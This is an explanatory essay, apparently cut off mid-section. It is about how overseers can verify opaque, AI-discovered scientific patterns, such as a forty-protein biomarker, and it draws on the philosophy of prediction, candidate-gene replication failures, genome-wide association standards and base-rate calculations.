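# Verifying patterns found by AI when people cannot check the reasoning

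## What has to be verified when the reasoning cannot be read

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find patterns in scientific data through reasoning that no person can follow. Suppose a hospital gives such a system protein measurements from several thousand stored blood samples, some from people with a disease and some from people without it. The system reports that a combination of forty proteins predicts who has the disease, and the prediction works very well on these samples. Specialists cannot say why these proteins matter, individually or together. The system's own explanation does not settle the question, because nobody can confirm that it describes what the system did. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the result and whether to test patients with it.

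If the result is sound, the forty proteins make up a biomarker, a measurable feature of the body that doctors can use to detect or predict a disease or a response to treatment. The pattern would then be a regularity, meaning that it holds beyond the data in which the system found it. The pattern could instead be an artifact, meaning that it comes from how people collected, processed, labelled or searched the data and not from the disease. Perhaps nurses drew blood from the patients in the morning and from the healthy volunteers in the afternoon, and the forty proteins vary with the time of day. The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to accept and use the result, and might be a laboratory head, a medical regulator or a safety team at an AI company.

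Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' name for the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot directly judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and lists self-critique and debate between AI systems among the proposals. Those methods mainly assess a system's defence of its answer. An overseer can also check a claim about blood and disease by examining more blood samples.

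### Checked proofs and claims about the world

Mathematicians can already accept a result without following how anyone arrived at it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks that every line follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier lines. If the check succeeds, the theorem holds, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement correctly translates the intended question. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) identifies this translation as a source of errors.

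They also explain why the method does not carry over to the natural sciences, which have no agreed set of axioms. Even the theories of gravity and quantum mechanics are not consistent with each other. The problem is worse for the blood samples, because there is no accepted theory from which to derive which proteins go with the disease. A partial version works in some areas of physics, where a system called AI-Descartes proposes formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover to check whether they follow from known theory. But Cornelio and colleagues say that such methods handle only particular kinds of problem in the physical sciences.

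The lack of a checker matters more as claims multiply. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes ideas as now abundant and relatively cheap, while validation stays slow and costly. Cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish, and automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. In one example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring behind cirrhosis, and the company's Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. Five drugs are far too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, and the company selected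 the example. Still, there were reasons behind all five picks, and it took the cell tests to show which ones worked.

### Why a test can stand in for the reasoning

Following an argument gives a reader reason to expect its conclusion to be true. Testing the conclusion on new cases gives a different kind of reason. If the forty proteins fit the hospital's samples only by accident, there is no reason to expect them to fit samples that the system never saw. To run this test, the overseer needs to know only what the claim is and how the new cases turned out.

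*Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads for toss 100. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also with heads for toss 100, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more. The chance of calling 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Unless we were nearly certain beforehand that no method could work, we should conclude that the second person has a reliable one, even though we don't know what it is.

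Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Now the person who only watched the tosses seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anybody can see what connects the sequence. Lange meant this as a correction to Maher. It also suggests why testing matters so much when an AI finds the pattern, since people depend more on a pattern's success with new cases when they are less able to see for themselves what connects the existing ones.

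The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data and code, and replicating it as getting it again from new data. A second team that reran the hospital's analysis on the hospital's samples might find a coding mistake or an invented number, but any difference between blood drawn in the morning and blood drawn in the afternoon would still affect the result.

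Three further practices make up most of what an overseer can do.

- **Held-out replication.** The team sets part of the data aside before the search begins and tries the finished pattern on that part alone. A pattern that only fitted quirks of the other samples should fail there.
- **Preregistration.** Before the test, the team makes a dated, unchangeable record of the claim, the data and the analysis. Nobody can then adjust the claim to suit the outcome without others noticing.
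- **Prospective testing.** The team applies the pattern to cases or experiments whose outcomes did not exist when it fixed the prediction. No search, however thorough, can have drawn on results that nobody had yet.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people weigh the grounds for it. A hypothesis that came to a chemist in a dream can still be justified if experiments support it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this distinction to explain how scientists obtain sound results with neural networks. These models learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, and people usually cannot read the rules they learn.

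One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic property that mathematicians call its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25. That told them a connection probably existed. They then measured which inputs affected the network's predictions most, found that three stood out, and combined those into a new quantity, the slope. Their first conjecture about slope and signature broke on counterexamples that they constructed on purpose. The repaired version is a theorem:

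|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)^−3

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a constant, and vol and inj are two other geometric quantities. The inequality limits the difference between the slope and twice the signature. Its proof does not use the network, so people can check it even though nobody can read the network.

Duede does not offer this reassurance for every use of AI. He argues that when people treat a network's output as the finding itself, its opacity does block justification, and that accuracy on held-out data usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires. The forty proteins are in this position because no theorem or theory can justify them instead. An overseer can respond by stating the pattern plainly, in terms that don't depend on the system, or by making the tests strong enough to justify the pattern on their own. Duede's doubt is convincing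 for the kind of test he has in mind, which uses a random portion of the same data, but less so for repeated success in other hospitals or for a randomised trial. Medicine has accepted treatments on trial evidence without a clear understanding of how they worked.

### When a passed test counts as evidence

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design. By these definitions, a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity, yet people often say the theory predicted it, because the drift seemingly played no part in the theory's construction. Similarly, ten-year-old blood samples can provide a real test of a pattern if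 the search that found it never used them. This is hard to establish for an AI system trained on much of the published record. When Co-Scientist gave the microbiologist José Penadés the same explanation of how some superbugs spread that his team had spent most of a decade working out and had not published, he first thought his computer had been compromised. He wrote to Google to ask, and the company confirmed that the system had not seen his work.

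Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting new data than for accommodating data already known. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that it makes no difference whether the hypothesis or the data came first, because people who predict usually have independent grounds for their hypothesis, and those grounds are what support it. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a more useful answer. Real data contain noise, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits the noise. This is called overfitting, and it makes the theory predict badly. The paper suggests that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

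They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's success earns it no extra credit. The same goes if we can score the two theories directly for their balance of fit and simplicity. One such score, the Akaike information criterion, is in the form they use

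log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

where L(M) is the best-fitting version of the model M and k is the number of its adjustable parameters. Ten more parameters have to raise the first term by more than ten to be worth having. But if we do not know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie built them, Penny's record of prediction is evidence that she did not overfit. An overseer facing an unreadable pattern is in this last situation. Nobody can compute a meaningful penalty for complexity without knowing how the system built the pattern or how many others it tried and dropped.

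Dellsén adds a point in favour of accommodation. Data that existed before a hypothesis are less likely to have been bent to suit it, whereas someone who collects data after forming a hypothesis has a motive to help it along. Dellsén acknowledges that this does not cancel the case for prediction. But it gives the overseer a reason to get the test data from someone other than the party that made the claim, whether that party is a company or an AI system that runs its own experiments.

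The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the most exact account of when passing a test should count in a claim's favor. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2026), data support a claim only if the claim agrees with them and very probably would not have passed so well had it been false. She calls the second condition severity. One study she has discussed compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs to compare, some were likely to look strong even if none was real, so although the correlations agree with the data, none has passed a severe test. A claim built from the data can still meet the severity condition. If a teacher reports the average of a class's test scores, that number comes straight from the scores, yet it could hardly fit them if it were wrong.

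A test is severe only with respect to a particular way of being wrong. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it gives almost no support to the claim that 90 per cent of swans are white, because it is also consistent with every other percentage above zero. In the hospital's case, suppose the forty proteins do well on held-out samples from the same collection. Luck is then a poor explanation, since a lucky pattern would probably have failed. But the time of day is still as good an explanation as before, because the held-out patients also gave blood in the morning.

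Some statisticians reject the whole approach. On one influential Bayesian view, once the data are in, what matters is how probable they are under each competing hypothesis, and what the procedure might have produced on another occasion is irrelevant. Mayo objects that someone who searches can nearly always construct a hypothesis that makes the data look probable. Bayesians can answer that a hypothesis tailored to the data deserves a low starting probability. That answer is fair in principle, but an overseer who cannot read the reasoning has little to base a starting probability on, and will probably still end up asking how the search was done.

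### Four claims that people run together

"The pattern works" can mean at least four things, and a test of one may be no test at all of another.

| Claim | What it means for the forty proteins | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts here | They separate sick from healthy among people like those in the hospital's samples | Held-out or fresh samples from the same hospital |
| It predicts elsewhere | They do so with other patients, staff and machines | Samples from an independent cohort, a group recruited and measured separately |
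| It is causal | Changing the proteins would change the course of the disease | An experiment that changes them |
| Acting on it helps | People whose doctors use the test end up better off | A randomised trial with and without the test |

The step from "here" to "elsewhere" depends on what the National Academies call generalizability, the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. The pattern involving morning blood samples would probably fail at this step if the second hospital keeps a different timetable.

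Prediction does not establish cause. Fever predicts infection well, but cooling the patient does not cure the infection. A biomarker can still be useful without being causal, since a doctor who sees the fever can treat the infection. So an overseer does not always have to verify every claim in the table in order. An overseer who wants to use the forty proteins to decide whom to treat can go from "predicts elsewhere" directly to a trial, but one who wants a drug that lowers those proteins also needs to verify the causal claim.

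People most easily miss the gap between predicting and helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues that models which predict patients' outcomes accurately can do harm once doctors use them to make decisions. For example, a model might mark certain patients as unlikely to survive an operation. If surgeons then stop operating on them, more of them die, which makes the model look accurate, and more data of this kind would only make it look better.

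A large trial of a blood test shows how hard it is to establish the last claim. Galleri, made by the company Grail, looks for signs of many cancers at once. The NHS-Galleri trial enrolled about 142,000 people in England, took blood from them at the start and after 12 and 24 months, and tested the samples from a randomly chosen half. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* that adding the yearly test to usual care did not significantly reduce diagnoses of late-stage cancer (stages III and IV) across twelve types that the researchers had named in advance. The researchers followed people for a median of 17 months after the third test, and a longer follow-up could still find a benefit. An editorial published alongside the results concluded that the test is not ready for population-wide screening. Measuring how well the test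 detects cancer could not, on its own, have shown whether adding it to usual care reduces late-stage diagnoses.

### Whether anyone has to understand the pattern

People disagree about how far testing can replace understanding. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter, a computational biologist, argues for understanding. He worries that AI systems will express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones. Chess players already trust engines whose moves they cannot explain, but those engines work within fixed rules. A scientific discovery has to become a therapy, a material or a policy before it is useful, which means passing through laboratories, clinics and regulators staffed by people. Carter writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." He fears that good findings will go unused because AI systems will produce more than any institution can absorb,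 and he wants AI systems built specifically to explain what other AI systems have found.

Bodkin and colleagues are stricter, at least about AI-written work inside AI companies. They call approval without comprehension meaningless, and they want independent auditors to question the responsible staff, who would have to answer without AI help. But they would not require the staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

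On the other side, *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a 2026 position paper, argues that understanding how a system works is valuable evidence but should not decide whether people may use it. Patients accept surgeons without knowing how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability, and a procedure for withdrawing the licence. In addition to good test results, the paper requires a defined area of use, monitoring after release, someone accountable, a way for those affected to appeal, and a way to revoke permission.

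The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are often talking about different things. Carter says that legibility is a matter of degree and gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Doctors do know what to give, to whom, and what to expect. Verification requires at least that much legibility. Without a list of the forty proteins the hospital's system uses and the rule for combining them, a second laboratory has nothing to measure and none of the four claims can be tested.

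Understanding the reasons also helps people detect artifacts, which is partly why the philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Duede quotes, values transparency. A specialist who noticed that many of the forty proteins rise and fall over the day would suspect the blood-drawing schedule within minutes, while a second cohort might take a year to expose it. The specialist would still need to check the suspicion, most simply by drawing some of the patients' blood in the afternoon.

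## How earlier biomarker and gene discoveries failed, and what made some reliable

In the 1990s and early 2000s, geneticists looked for the causes of common diseases by starting with genes whose biology they thought they understood. Later studies failed to confirm most of their findings. Geneticists then moved to a method that ignores biology during the search, and their findings became much more reliable. The two periods produced many claims about complicated biology, and larger studies have since shown which were reliable.

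### Candidate genes

Human DNA differs between people at millions of places, and geneticists call each alternative version a variant. Measuring variants used to be expensive, so a team would choose a candidate gene, one whose known function suggested a role in the disease, and measure one or two variants in it. The team then compared a few hundred people with and without the disease. Chance alone produces some difference between two such groups. If a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, the team reported an association.

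In depression research, the favourite candidate was the gene for the protein that transports serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain that psychiatrists believed was important in the illness. The gene has a common variant, 5-HTTLPR, which is large and so fairly easy to measure. Early studies linked it to depression, but replications gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short form of the variant. By 2018 their paper had over 8,000 citations. Other researchers suggested that different variants in the same genes were responsible. Either idea could have been right, but together they meant that a failed replication was hardly evidence against the gene, because someone could always object that the study had looked at the wrong people or the wrong variant.

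Genetic associations with other diseases also often failed to replicate. Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002), in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only 6 had replicated consistently. Buxbaum, Baron-Cohen and Devlin (2010), in *Genetics in psychiatry*, explain that "consistently" meant a positive result in at least 75 per cent of the follow-up studies. One of the 6 was the link between the APOE gene and Alzheimer's disease.

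Well over half of the other 160 associations had been found again at least once, but one success among several attempts is weak evidence that an association is real. If ten teams test an association that isn't real, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it.

Some of the inconsistent associations were probably real but weak. Buxbaum and colleagues describe a later analysis that pooled the follow-up studies of 25 associations and supported 8 of them. Those 8 typically had odds ratios below 1.25. An odds ratio is the odds of disease in people with the variant divided by the odds in people without it, so 1 means no difference. A study needs at least 500 patients and 500 healthy people to detect even an odds ratio near 1.5, and roughly ten times as many to detect one near 1.1.

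Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, retested the depression genes with far more data. They identified 18 genes that had been studied for depression at least ten times, and registered their main analysis plan before running it. Their samples covered 621,214 people. For 16 of the genes, one variant dominated the literature, and they tested that variant against eight measures of depression. They also tested whether each variant had a larger effect in people who had been through childhood abuse, other trauma or poverty. Their significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the many ways of testing each one.

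Only one variant passed, on one of the eight measures, and its effect was so small that a study would need over 100,000 people to detect it reliably. No combination of a variant and a hardship passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was associated with depression when the team combined all its variants, but only in one of the two large datasets.

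Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to find their effects. But in Border and colleagues' data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66. Measurements good enough to show that should also have been good enough to show a sizeable effect of a gene. The team also simulated much worse data, in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Even then, their study would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of finding.

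Small studies help explain why the literature had looked so promising. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, published between 2000 and 2009, of how genes and environment combine in psychiatric conditions. The median study had 345 participants. The strongest variant in the largest genome-wide study of depression at that time had an odds ratio of 1.044, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 34,100 people. A study a hundredth of that size can report such an effect only by greatly overestimating it. In the same review, 96 per cent of first reports were positive, compared with 27 per cent of replication attempts, and the negative replications were larger than the positive ones.

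Pooling the published studies did not solve the problem, because it left out results that researchers never published. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists 26 depression genes for which researchers had pooled studies, and seven were significant at the 5 per cent level. Border and colleagues later tested variants in five of those seven, including the serotonin gene, and none passed.

### What genome-wide studies changed

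A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests many variants across the whole genome for association with one trait, so researchers don't have to choose a gene first. The method became practical when laboratories could measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once at low cost, and the first successful studies appeared in 2005.

Geneticists knew that a search of this size would produce thousands of false alarms at the old 5 per cent threshold. They settled on a threshold of 5 in 100 million, which is 5 per cent divided by about a million independent tests. Hardly any variant for a common disease can pass it in a sample of a few hundred people, so research groups had to pool their data. The depression study with the 1.044 odds ratio compared 135,458 patients with 344,901 other people.

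Geneticists also changed what they expected of a publication. In 2007 a working group of two US research institutes proposed what should count as replicating a genetic association, and *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* reports that replication soon became a common criterion for reviewers. Buxbaum and colleagues call a replication in the same report indispensable, but warn that splitting one sample in two may not be enough, because both halves can contain the same errors in diagnosis or in reading the DNA.

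### How well genome-wide findings replicate

O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, tested 6,289 associations that had passed the threshold for genome-wide significance in earlier studies, using data from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers. They counted an association as replicated only if it passed the same threshold again, in the same direction. Overall, 85.0 per cent did. The rate was 94.8 per cent for measured quantities such as blood pressure, but only 58.1 per cent for diagnoses. Among the diagnoses, asthma and eczema had low rates, while coronary artery disease had a rate of 94 per cent. They suspect that some associations failed to replicate partly because the diagnoses came from untidy medical records, and partly because some of the samples were still too small.

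These figures are not directly comparable with Hirschhorn's 6 out of 166, because those associations had to be confirmed in several studies rather than one. The difference is still very large, especially since a candidate-gene replication only had to reach the 5 per cent significance level.

Other replication rates for genome-wide findings are lower. *LabWAS* replicated 982 of 1,313 known associations with laboratory measurements such as blood sugar, or 74.8 per cent. *Beyond volume*, a study of the genetics of brain shape, replicated 76 of its own 148 associations in 4,961 people held out of the search. According to *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*, only 40 per cent of reported associations pass the genome-wide threshold again. A rate like that could mean that many of the associations are false, or that the follow-up studies were too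 small to find real ones.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, found a way to tell these apart. They calculated how many associations should replicate if all of them were real, and compared that with how many did. They could use only 100 of 332 papers on measured traits, mostly because the others left out necessary data. The original effect sizes in those 100 implied that 1,498 of 1,652 associations would reach the 5 per cent level in the replication sample, but only 793 did.

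Much of the gap came from the winner's curse, the overestimate that results from reporting only the largest of many noisy estimates. When Palmer and Pe'er corrected for it, they expected 888 replications. The rest of the gap came from papers that overstated how many people were measured for each variant and papers that tested the association in people of a different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, they predicted 458 replications out of 707 and observed 457.

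That match is better evidence than a high replication rate, because it accounts for the failures as well as the successes. But it covers only measured traits and comes from the minority of papers that reported their numbers properly. *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) finds that the winner's curse often does not explain all the failures, and adds a term for confounding that differs from study to study.

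### Accepted before anyone could explain them

Geneticists accepted these associations without knowing how the variants act or, usually, which variant acts. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant associated with a disease may only be a marker for another one nearby. Palmer and Pe'er point out that the causal variant is generally unknown and that a study may not even have measured it. *Integrating multi-omics with machine learning* (Lv, Guo et al., October 2026) still describes a gap between the variants researchers have catalogued and what is known about their effects.

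In 1999 the journal *Nature Genetics* asked for associations that made biological sense. A decade later, Buxbaum and colleagues called biological plausibility a bonus for genome-wide studies, but not necessarily a requirement. They wrote that a true finding may not fit current ideas about a disease, and that anyone can invent a story linking a gene active in the brain to a psychiatric condition. The candidate genes for depression had plausible biological explanations, but as a group they were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

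This is probably the best precedent for accepting a pattern that nobody can explain. Knowing what a variant does still helped somewhat to predict whether its association would replicate, but it could not replace a large sample and a strict threshold. In a subset of the papers that Palmer and Pe'er studied, variants that alter a protein made up 2.9 per cent of the associations that researchers tried to replicate and 5.2 per cent of those that passed the stricter of two replication tests.

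The forty proteins from the hospital's blood samples are harder to verify than a genetic association. Geneticists knew roughly how many independent tests they were making, whereas the hospital may have no idea how many combinations its AI system tried. A genetic claim is also simple, since it concerns one variant and one trait. *Molecular signatures from omics data* (Sung, Wang and colleagues, 2012) adds that a person's DNA sequence stays essentially the same throughout life. The proteins in the blood can change with the disease and with the time of day the blood is drawn.

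Replication showed that the variants predict the traits, but it did not show that they cause the traits or that acting on the variants would help patients.

### Ancestry and transfer between populations

Genome-wide studies can still produce false associations, and differences in ancestry are the best known cause. Suppose the patients are more likely than the healthy volunteers to have Finnish ancestors. Every variant more common in Finland will then look associated with the disease, even if it has no effect, and a larger sample will only make the false association look more certain. Researchers can avoid this by comparing members of the same family. They can also use the many variants they measure to estimate each person's ancestry and adjust for it, which a candidate-gene team with two variants could not do.

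Findings may also fail to replicate in other populations. In the papers that Palmer and Pe'er analysed, 88 per cent of the people in the discovery samples had European ancestry, compared with about 13 per cent of the world's population. A marker near a causal variant may track it well in Europeans but poorly elsewhere, because populations differ in which variants people tend to inherit together. When researchers tried to replicate findings across continental ancestries, the associations with the best chance of replicating did so less often than predicted. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, however, concludes that many associations do replicate across populations because the populations share the underlying causal variants.

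Both findings can be true, because an association may point to the same stretch of DNA everywhere even though its measured strength varies from place to place. This variation matters most for polygenic scores, which predict a person's risk by adding up the small effects of many variants, along with any errors in those effects. *Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic Scores* reports that the scores transfer poorly between populations and that their accuracy for most traits, measured by AUROC, is below 0.7. The AUROC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forty proteins resemble a polygenic score more than a single variant, because they also depend on a rule that gives each measurement an exact weight.

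Even a study done within one city may not represent the people who live there. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* reports that who is in a health system's biobank affects what researchers find there and what they can replicate.

### Effects that shrink

The winner's curse also affects biomarkers, and it can make a useless test look ready for patients. In 2011, Ioannidis and Panagiotou compared the effects reported in highly cited biomarker papers with those in later meta-analyses, which pool the studies on a question. Most of the effects were smaller in the meta-analyses.

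*The projack* gives an example from psoriasis, a skin disease. Researchers tested 480,000 variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 other people, then measured ten of the top variants in a new sample of 5,000 patients and 5,000 others. All ten associations were weaker in the new sample, with odds ratios closer to 1. The largest odds ratio, 2.78, shrank comparatively little, so the most striking result is not always the most exaggerated. Even if the associations were real, the first estimates could mislead someone who used them to plan a trial or advise a patient.

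A worse case involved drugs for rheumatoid arthritis that block an inflammatory protein called TNF. They do not work for everyone, and doctors would like to know in advance who will respond. A genome-wide study reported associations between 16 variants and patients' response that were strong enough, in theory, to guide treatment. *Lack of replication of genetic predictors for the rheumatoid arthritis response* tested the same variants in a moderately larger group of patients, with a very good chance of detecting effects that strong. None of the 16 associations replicated. The first study had searched the whole genome, but doing so does not by itself make results reliable. Its sample was small, and its researchers had said that the results needed replication.

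### Two gene lists with three genes in common

Many biomarkers are signatures, which Sung and colleagues define as a set of measurements and a fixed procedure for turning them into a prediction. The forty proteins and the rule for combining them would be one. In the early 2000s, two research groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours to find signatures that predicted whether the cancer would spread. One group reported 70 genes and the other 76. *Analyzing biomarker discovery* (Forouzandeh, Rutar and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two lists shared only 3 genes.

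The lists could differ without any of them being wrong. Ein-Dor and colleagues, whose work Forouzandeh and colleagues describe, found that different subsets of patients from a single dataset also gave different lists. Many genes were associated with the outcome, and which ones ranked highest depended on which patients were in the sample. Ein-Dor and colleagues later calculated that each study would need at least several thousand patients to guarantee that two breast cancer lists shared half their genes.

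A simplified example shows how such lists can still predict about equally well. Suppose that 1,000 genes all reflect how fast a tumour is growing, each with a correlation of 0.3, and that growth determines whether the cancer spreads. In a study of 100 patients, the measured correlations will typically be off by about 0.1 in either direction, so the top of the ranking is mostly luck. Two groups that picked 70 and 76 of these genes in this way would share about five. But averaging many genes cancels most of the noise in each. If that noise is independent, the average of k genes that each have correlation r with growth will itself have a correlation of

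√( k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²) )

With r = 0.3 and k = 70, this comes to 0.93. The averages of two lists with no genes in common would correlate at about 0.88, so they would rank most patients similarly. Noise in real tumours is not fully independent, which would lower these figures, but the principle holds. For the same reason, even randomly chosen genes can sometimes predict how breast cancer will progress.

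The 70-gene list did become a reliable test, called MammaPrint. It passed validation in independent groups of patients, the US Food and Drug Administration approved it, and doctors use it to help decide which patients need chemotherapy. Its success does not mean that those 70 genes drive the disease, or that a different set of 70 would work less well.

The first forty proteins might therefore still predict the disease even if a second search of the hospital's data produced forty different ones. The overseer should test directly whether they do. Finding the same forty again would not prove it, since, as Forouzandeh and colleagues point out, a method that declared every gene a biomarker would be perfectly reproducible.

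### Signatures found by machine learning

MammaPrint is unusual among such signatures. Sung and colleagues wrote in 2012 that, with a few exceptions, signatures had performed inconsistently on independent patients and had often failed to improve on standard clinical measurements. They blamed small samples, noisy measurements and batch effects, which are differences caused by when, where or how people processed the samples. Similar problems caused a celebrated protein test for ovarian cancer to fail.

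Sung and colleagues also describe a common mistake in analysis. Researchers use all the samples to pick the measurements that best separate sick from healthy people, and only then divide the samples into one part for building the model and another for testing it. Because the test samples influenced the choice of measurements, the test score is far too high. Sung and colleagues say that a model can get a perfect score this way even when the "sick" and "healthy" labels are random.

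Machine learning has not removed these problems, and it makes some of them more likely. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that these methods are good at finding answers in large datasets but tend to overfit, and that a study may need thousands of patients when the effects are modest. Lv and colleagues describe the same difficulty with models that merge a patient's genes, proteins and other measurements into one long list, because the measurements then vastly outnumber the patients. Such models are also impractical, because a hospital would have to run all the laboratory tests to make one prediction.

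Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-omics strategies for biomarker discovery and application in personalized oncology*, list reproducibility and clinical validation in diverse patients among the major remaining challenges. Their examples of clinically validated gene-activity signatures are two breast cancer tests, MammaPrint and the 21-gene Oncotype DX, each supported by a large trial. Sung and colleagues had used MammaPrint as their success story thirteen years earlier. The choice of examples in two reviews is weak evidence about a whole field, but it suggests that better methods for finding signatures have increased the number doctors can rely on by less than one might expect.

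### Causes of failure and the checks that match them

Most of these failures had ordinary causes, and someone could have looked for each of them without understanding the biology.

| Cause of failure | Example | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people for the likely size of the effect | Gene-and-environment studies with a median of 345 participants | Calculate beforehand how large a sample the study needs |
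| Many patterns tried, with a threshold suited to one | Candidate genes tested at the 5 per cent level | Count every pattern tried and tighten the threshold to match |
| Positive results published more often than negative ones | First reports 96 per cent positive, replication attempts 27 per cent | Register studies in advance, then run one large test and publish it whatever the result |
| A claim that changes after each failure | The serotonin gene and depression | Make a dated record of the exact claim before the test |
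| Different ancestry among patients and healthy volunteers | Variants that are merely more common in one group | Compare relatives, or estimate ancestry from many variants and adjust for it |
| Different handling of samples from sick and healthy people | The ovarian cancer protein test | Mix both kinds of sample in every batch, and look for differences by date, machine and staff |
| Test samples used to choose the measurements | Signatures with near-perfect scores that fail on new patients | Choose measurements without the test samples, and rerun the whole analysis with shuffled labels |
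| A signature still open to change during testing | The Duke University signatures for choosing chemotherapy | Fix the complete procedure before anyone applies it to test data |
| Effect size taken from the study that found the pattern | The ten psoriasis variants | Estimate the effect from new people only |
| Discovery in one kind of population | Polygenic scores built mainly on people of European ancestry | Test on independent groups from several places |
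| A list of predictors mistaken for a list of causes | The 70-gene and 76-gene signatures | Repeat the search on subsets of the data to see whether the list changes, and run experiments before claiming a cause |

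## Count the patterns searched and set the standard of evidence

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Researchers often accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05, but how likely such a result is to be right depends on what they were testing. Suppose a company runs trials of 200 drugs, half of which work, and each trial has a power of 0.8, meaning an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real effect. About 80 of the working drugs pass, along with about 5 of the useless ones, so a positive result is right 94 per cent of the time.

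Now suppose the hospital's AI system screens a million patterns, of which 100 are real. At the same threshold and power, about 80 real patterns pass, and so do about 50,000 false ones. A positive result is now right about once in 600 times. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula:

share of positive findings that are true = (1−β)R / ((1−β)R + α)

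Here R is the ratio of true to false candidates, α is the threshold and 1−β is the power. R is 1 for the drugs and about 1 in 10,000 for the patterns.

The number of tests does not appear in the formula, so one pattern drawn at random from the million and tested alone would be just as doubtful if it passed. Long searches are risky partly because they include many unlikely candidates and partly because people tend to report only the best result. Among a million false patterns, the smallest p-value will typically be around one in a million, which would be impressive if that pattern were the only one tested.

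### Repeat the test or raise the bar

Replication with new people removes false patterns quickly. If each replication uses the same threshold and power, about 80 per cent of the remaining real patterns pass each time, but only 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Real patterns left | False patterns left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80 | 50,000 | 0.16% |
| First replication | 64 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
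| Second replication | 51 | 125 | 29% |
| Third replication | 41 | 6 | 87% |

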